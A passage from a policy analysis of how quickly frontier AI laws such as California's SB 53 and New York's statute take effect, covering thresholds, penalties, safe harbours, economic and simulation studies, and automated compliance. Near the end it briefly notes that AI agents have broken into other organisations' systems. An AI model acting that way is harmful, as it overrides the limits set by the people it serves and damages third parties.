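The formula shouldn't be extrapolated too far. The longest estimate for an evaluation law, from introduction to binding date, is 54 months. Over that period, the formula gives growth of more than 11,000 times, which is hard to believe.

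### Which design choices trade depth for speed?

Legislators save the most time by letting developers write their own frameworks, though these can be vague. California could partly fix this by giving an agency the power to set minimum contents later. In Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues argue that the state's first decisions, including how detailed frameworks must be, will shape how it manages AI risks for years. If so, it may be hard to get developers to write detailed frameworks once they are used to vague ones.

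An agency can also update a rule faster than a legislature can, which matters most for the thresholds that decide whom a law covers. Training a model with 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023, according to O'Keefe and Frazier's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Cheaper computing will gradually bring smaller companies over that threshold. Newer models do more of their reasoning after training, so training computation has become a less reliable sign of ability. Bommasani and colleagues recommend letting officials replace the measure as well as change the number. One alternative measure is a company's total spending on AI research or computing.

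Starting with the largest companies is quick because they can best afford to comply. According to National Law Review, New York requires all frontier developers to report incidents and publish basic reports on their models, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish frameworks. The risk is that the requirements never extend to smaller companies. American regulators kept postponing audits of small companies' financial controls until Congress permanently exempted those companies. A fixed date for smaller developers would reduce that risk, though legislators can still move it. A law could also phase in duties by model, starting with each developer's most capable one, much as the stability control rule covered a growing share of each carmaker's vehicles.

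Penalties affect how soon companies comply once a rule takes effect. New York can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, The Paypers reports. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is less than one day's revenue. A developer that expects to lose more by delaying a release may prefer to pay the fine. Larger fines would make that choice less attractive, but they would also give the developer more reason to hide a violation.

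A safe harbour protects companies that meet stated conditions from some or all penalties. It can speed up reporting, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends trying one for early and candid reports. The paper also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, which the EU's reporting rules do not require. Investigations would take longer to set up than a reporting form, but a state could begin collecting reports while it hired investigators. Safe harbours can also cover compliance, but developers who are protected once they pass a particular test have little reason to do better, as happened with scrubbers that removed exactly the required share of sulphur.

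A rule could control how developers use their computing power instead of relying on safety tests. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a "safety floor", which moves some computing power from serving customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone. Legislators could write such a rule without waiting for agreed tests. Enforcing it later would be difficult, because the regulator would have to confirm that the computing power went to safety research, and much AI research could plausibly be labelled as either safety or capability research.

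### What do the economic model and the simulation add?

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing companies. The companies bear the cost when the model misbehaves, for example by giving a customer bad legal advice. Both the provider and the companies can pay for extra safety training. The safety investment behind each company's product then comes to:

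S = max(k, n^ρ)

Here k is the total a company wants for commercial reasons, n is the provider's investment, and ρ (between 0 and 1) measures how well the provider's work carries over to the company's tasks.

Suppose a company wants 100 units of safety and the provider supplies 40, so the company adds 60. If a regulator makes the provider supply 70, the company cuts its own contribution to 30 and the total stays at 100. Only a requirement above 100 makes the product safer. A minimum standard for the companies likewise changes nothing unless it exceeds what they would have chosen anyway, which is the same problem that codifying rules have.

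Tsoy also finds that the provider may invest too little, because it isn't paid for all the benefits its customers get from its work. A moderate rule can therefore raise the industry's total profit as well as safety. A very strict rule could drive the provider out of the market or keep companies from using the model. Fines raise investment but reduce profits, while subsidies raise both at public expense.

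These results depend on Tsoy's assumptions, including perfect enforcement, which no regulator in the historical cases achieved. The model doesn't represent calendar time, so it can't show how long a rule takes to work. It also leaves out catastrophic risks. This omission matters because companies choose their level of safety according to their own losses, and a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which Tsoy discusses, weak regulation could reduce safety. Tsoy found no such effect after modelling competition and bargaining directly. Both models are reasonable but give different answers about the direction of the effect, so neither can settle the policy question.

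Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, a regulator and other participants. They tested whether keeping benchmark questions and scoring secret brought scores closer to what customers experienced. In versions where language models made the strategic decisions each simulated month, the gap shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened on the other three.

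The gap widened when the secret version of a benchmark gave more credit to abilities developers had already built up. For example, a secret test of clinical knowledge gave some extra credit for general reasoning, which the models were better at, so scores rose even though the models had not become more useful to doctors. A regulator that keeps tests secret so that developers can't train for them should therefore check that the secret version still measures the same thing.

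The simulation doesn't estimate how fast a mandate would work. Dave and colleagues list transparency laws and audits as cases that others could run, but haven't run them. They also set the weights behind every score by hand and describe the results as hypotheses, so the figures from a run aren't forecasts. After a critical incident in one run, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share within a month, and the regulator ordered an audit five months later.

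### Could AI do the compliance work?

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to do much of the work of complying with AI laws. These systems could run evaluations, watch for security incidents, write transparency reports and answer regulators' questions. O'Keefe and Frazier place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that cheaper compliance would make the choice less difficult.

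A proposed "automatability trigger" would delay a law until software can do most of the compliance work. In the proposal's example, a law restricts exports of models that could help a non-expert engineer a pathogen. The law takes effect one month after the US commerce secretary finds that an automated system can identify such models. The system must wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones. It must also cost no more than $10,000 per model and be available to every company on fair terms.

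The 1% limits would be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a system misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, a regulator would have to test it on about 300 of them without a miss. Nobody has 300 frontier models known to be able to help engineer a pathogen. The regulator would have to use weaker models or artificial examples, which might not resemble truly dangerous ones.

The trigger also makes the lead time unknown instead of fixed. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous abilities could arrive before the software that checks for them, so the law would start too late. They argue that the promise of a future market would encourage companies to build the software. But the developers best able to build it might prefer the law never to start. Setting a latest start date, as the European Commission did in its original proposal to delay its high-risk duties, would limit both problems.

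Even without a trigger, automation can shorten only some of the five periods. O'Keefe and Frazier note that it can't replace human testers where a rule requires them, or shorten a fixed wait such as a six-month ban on releasing a model's weights. If automation halved a laggard's time to first compliance with an evaluation law, it would save six weeks to six months out of a total of 36 to 90 months. Automation could help more by letting an agency draft and compare many versions of a rule, though someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

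### Should legislators act early or wait for evidence?

Bommasani and colleagues argue for acting while policy is still easy to shape. They point to the internet, where early technical choices persisted after their risks became clear. They also argue that governments can act on a harm before seeing it happen, just as people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. The evidence can change within months. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft in March 2025, and by the final version in June they judged that there was stronger evidence on weapons risks and loss of control.

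Americans for Responsible Innovation considers SB 53 too weak to be a federal standard and quotes Governor Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

The opposite worry is that governments will lock in the wrong rules. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for avoiding rigid technical requirements and leaving room to build rules "around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Some American workplace standards have barely changed in decades, which supports this concern.

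Regulation can also remove useful products. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a study finding that the EU's privacy law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear. The comparison probably exaggerates the danger, because that law applied to a vast number of small companies and the frontier AI laws apply to a few large ones.

Both sides accept some compulsory disclosure now. They disagree mainly about detailed tests and audits, where the case for waiting is stronger because a poor test could mislead regulators for years. The case for waiting is weak for incident reporting, because the reports are one of the main ways to get the evidence legislators would be waiting for. The risks are also no longer hypothetical, since AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems.

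If a legislature puts off an audit bill for two years to see whether audits are necessary, even a leading developer might not change its conduct for more than five years, because the mandate will still take time to work once it passes. A government can shorten that delay by starting the slow work, such as training evaluators and comparing test methods, before it decides what to require. New York has started some of this work. Before its requirements took effect, the state opened a portal for developers and announced an AI enforcement unit. It also launched a centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, to evaluate advanced AI systems, The Paypers reports. The state can still reconsider which tests to require.
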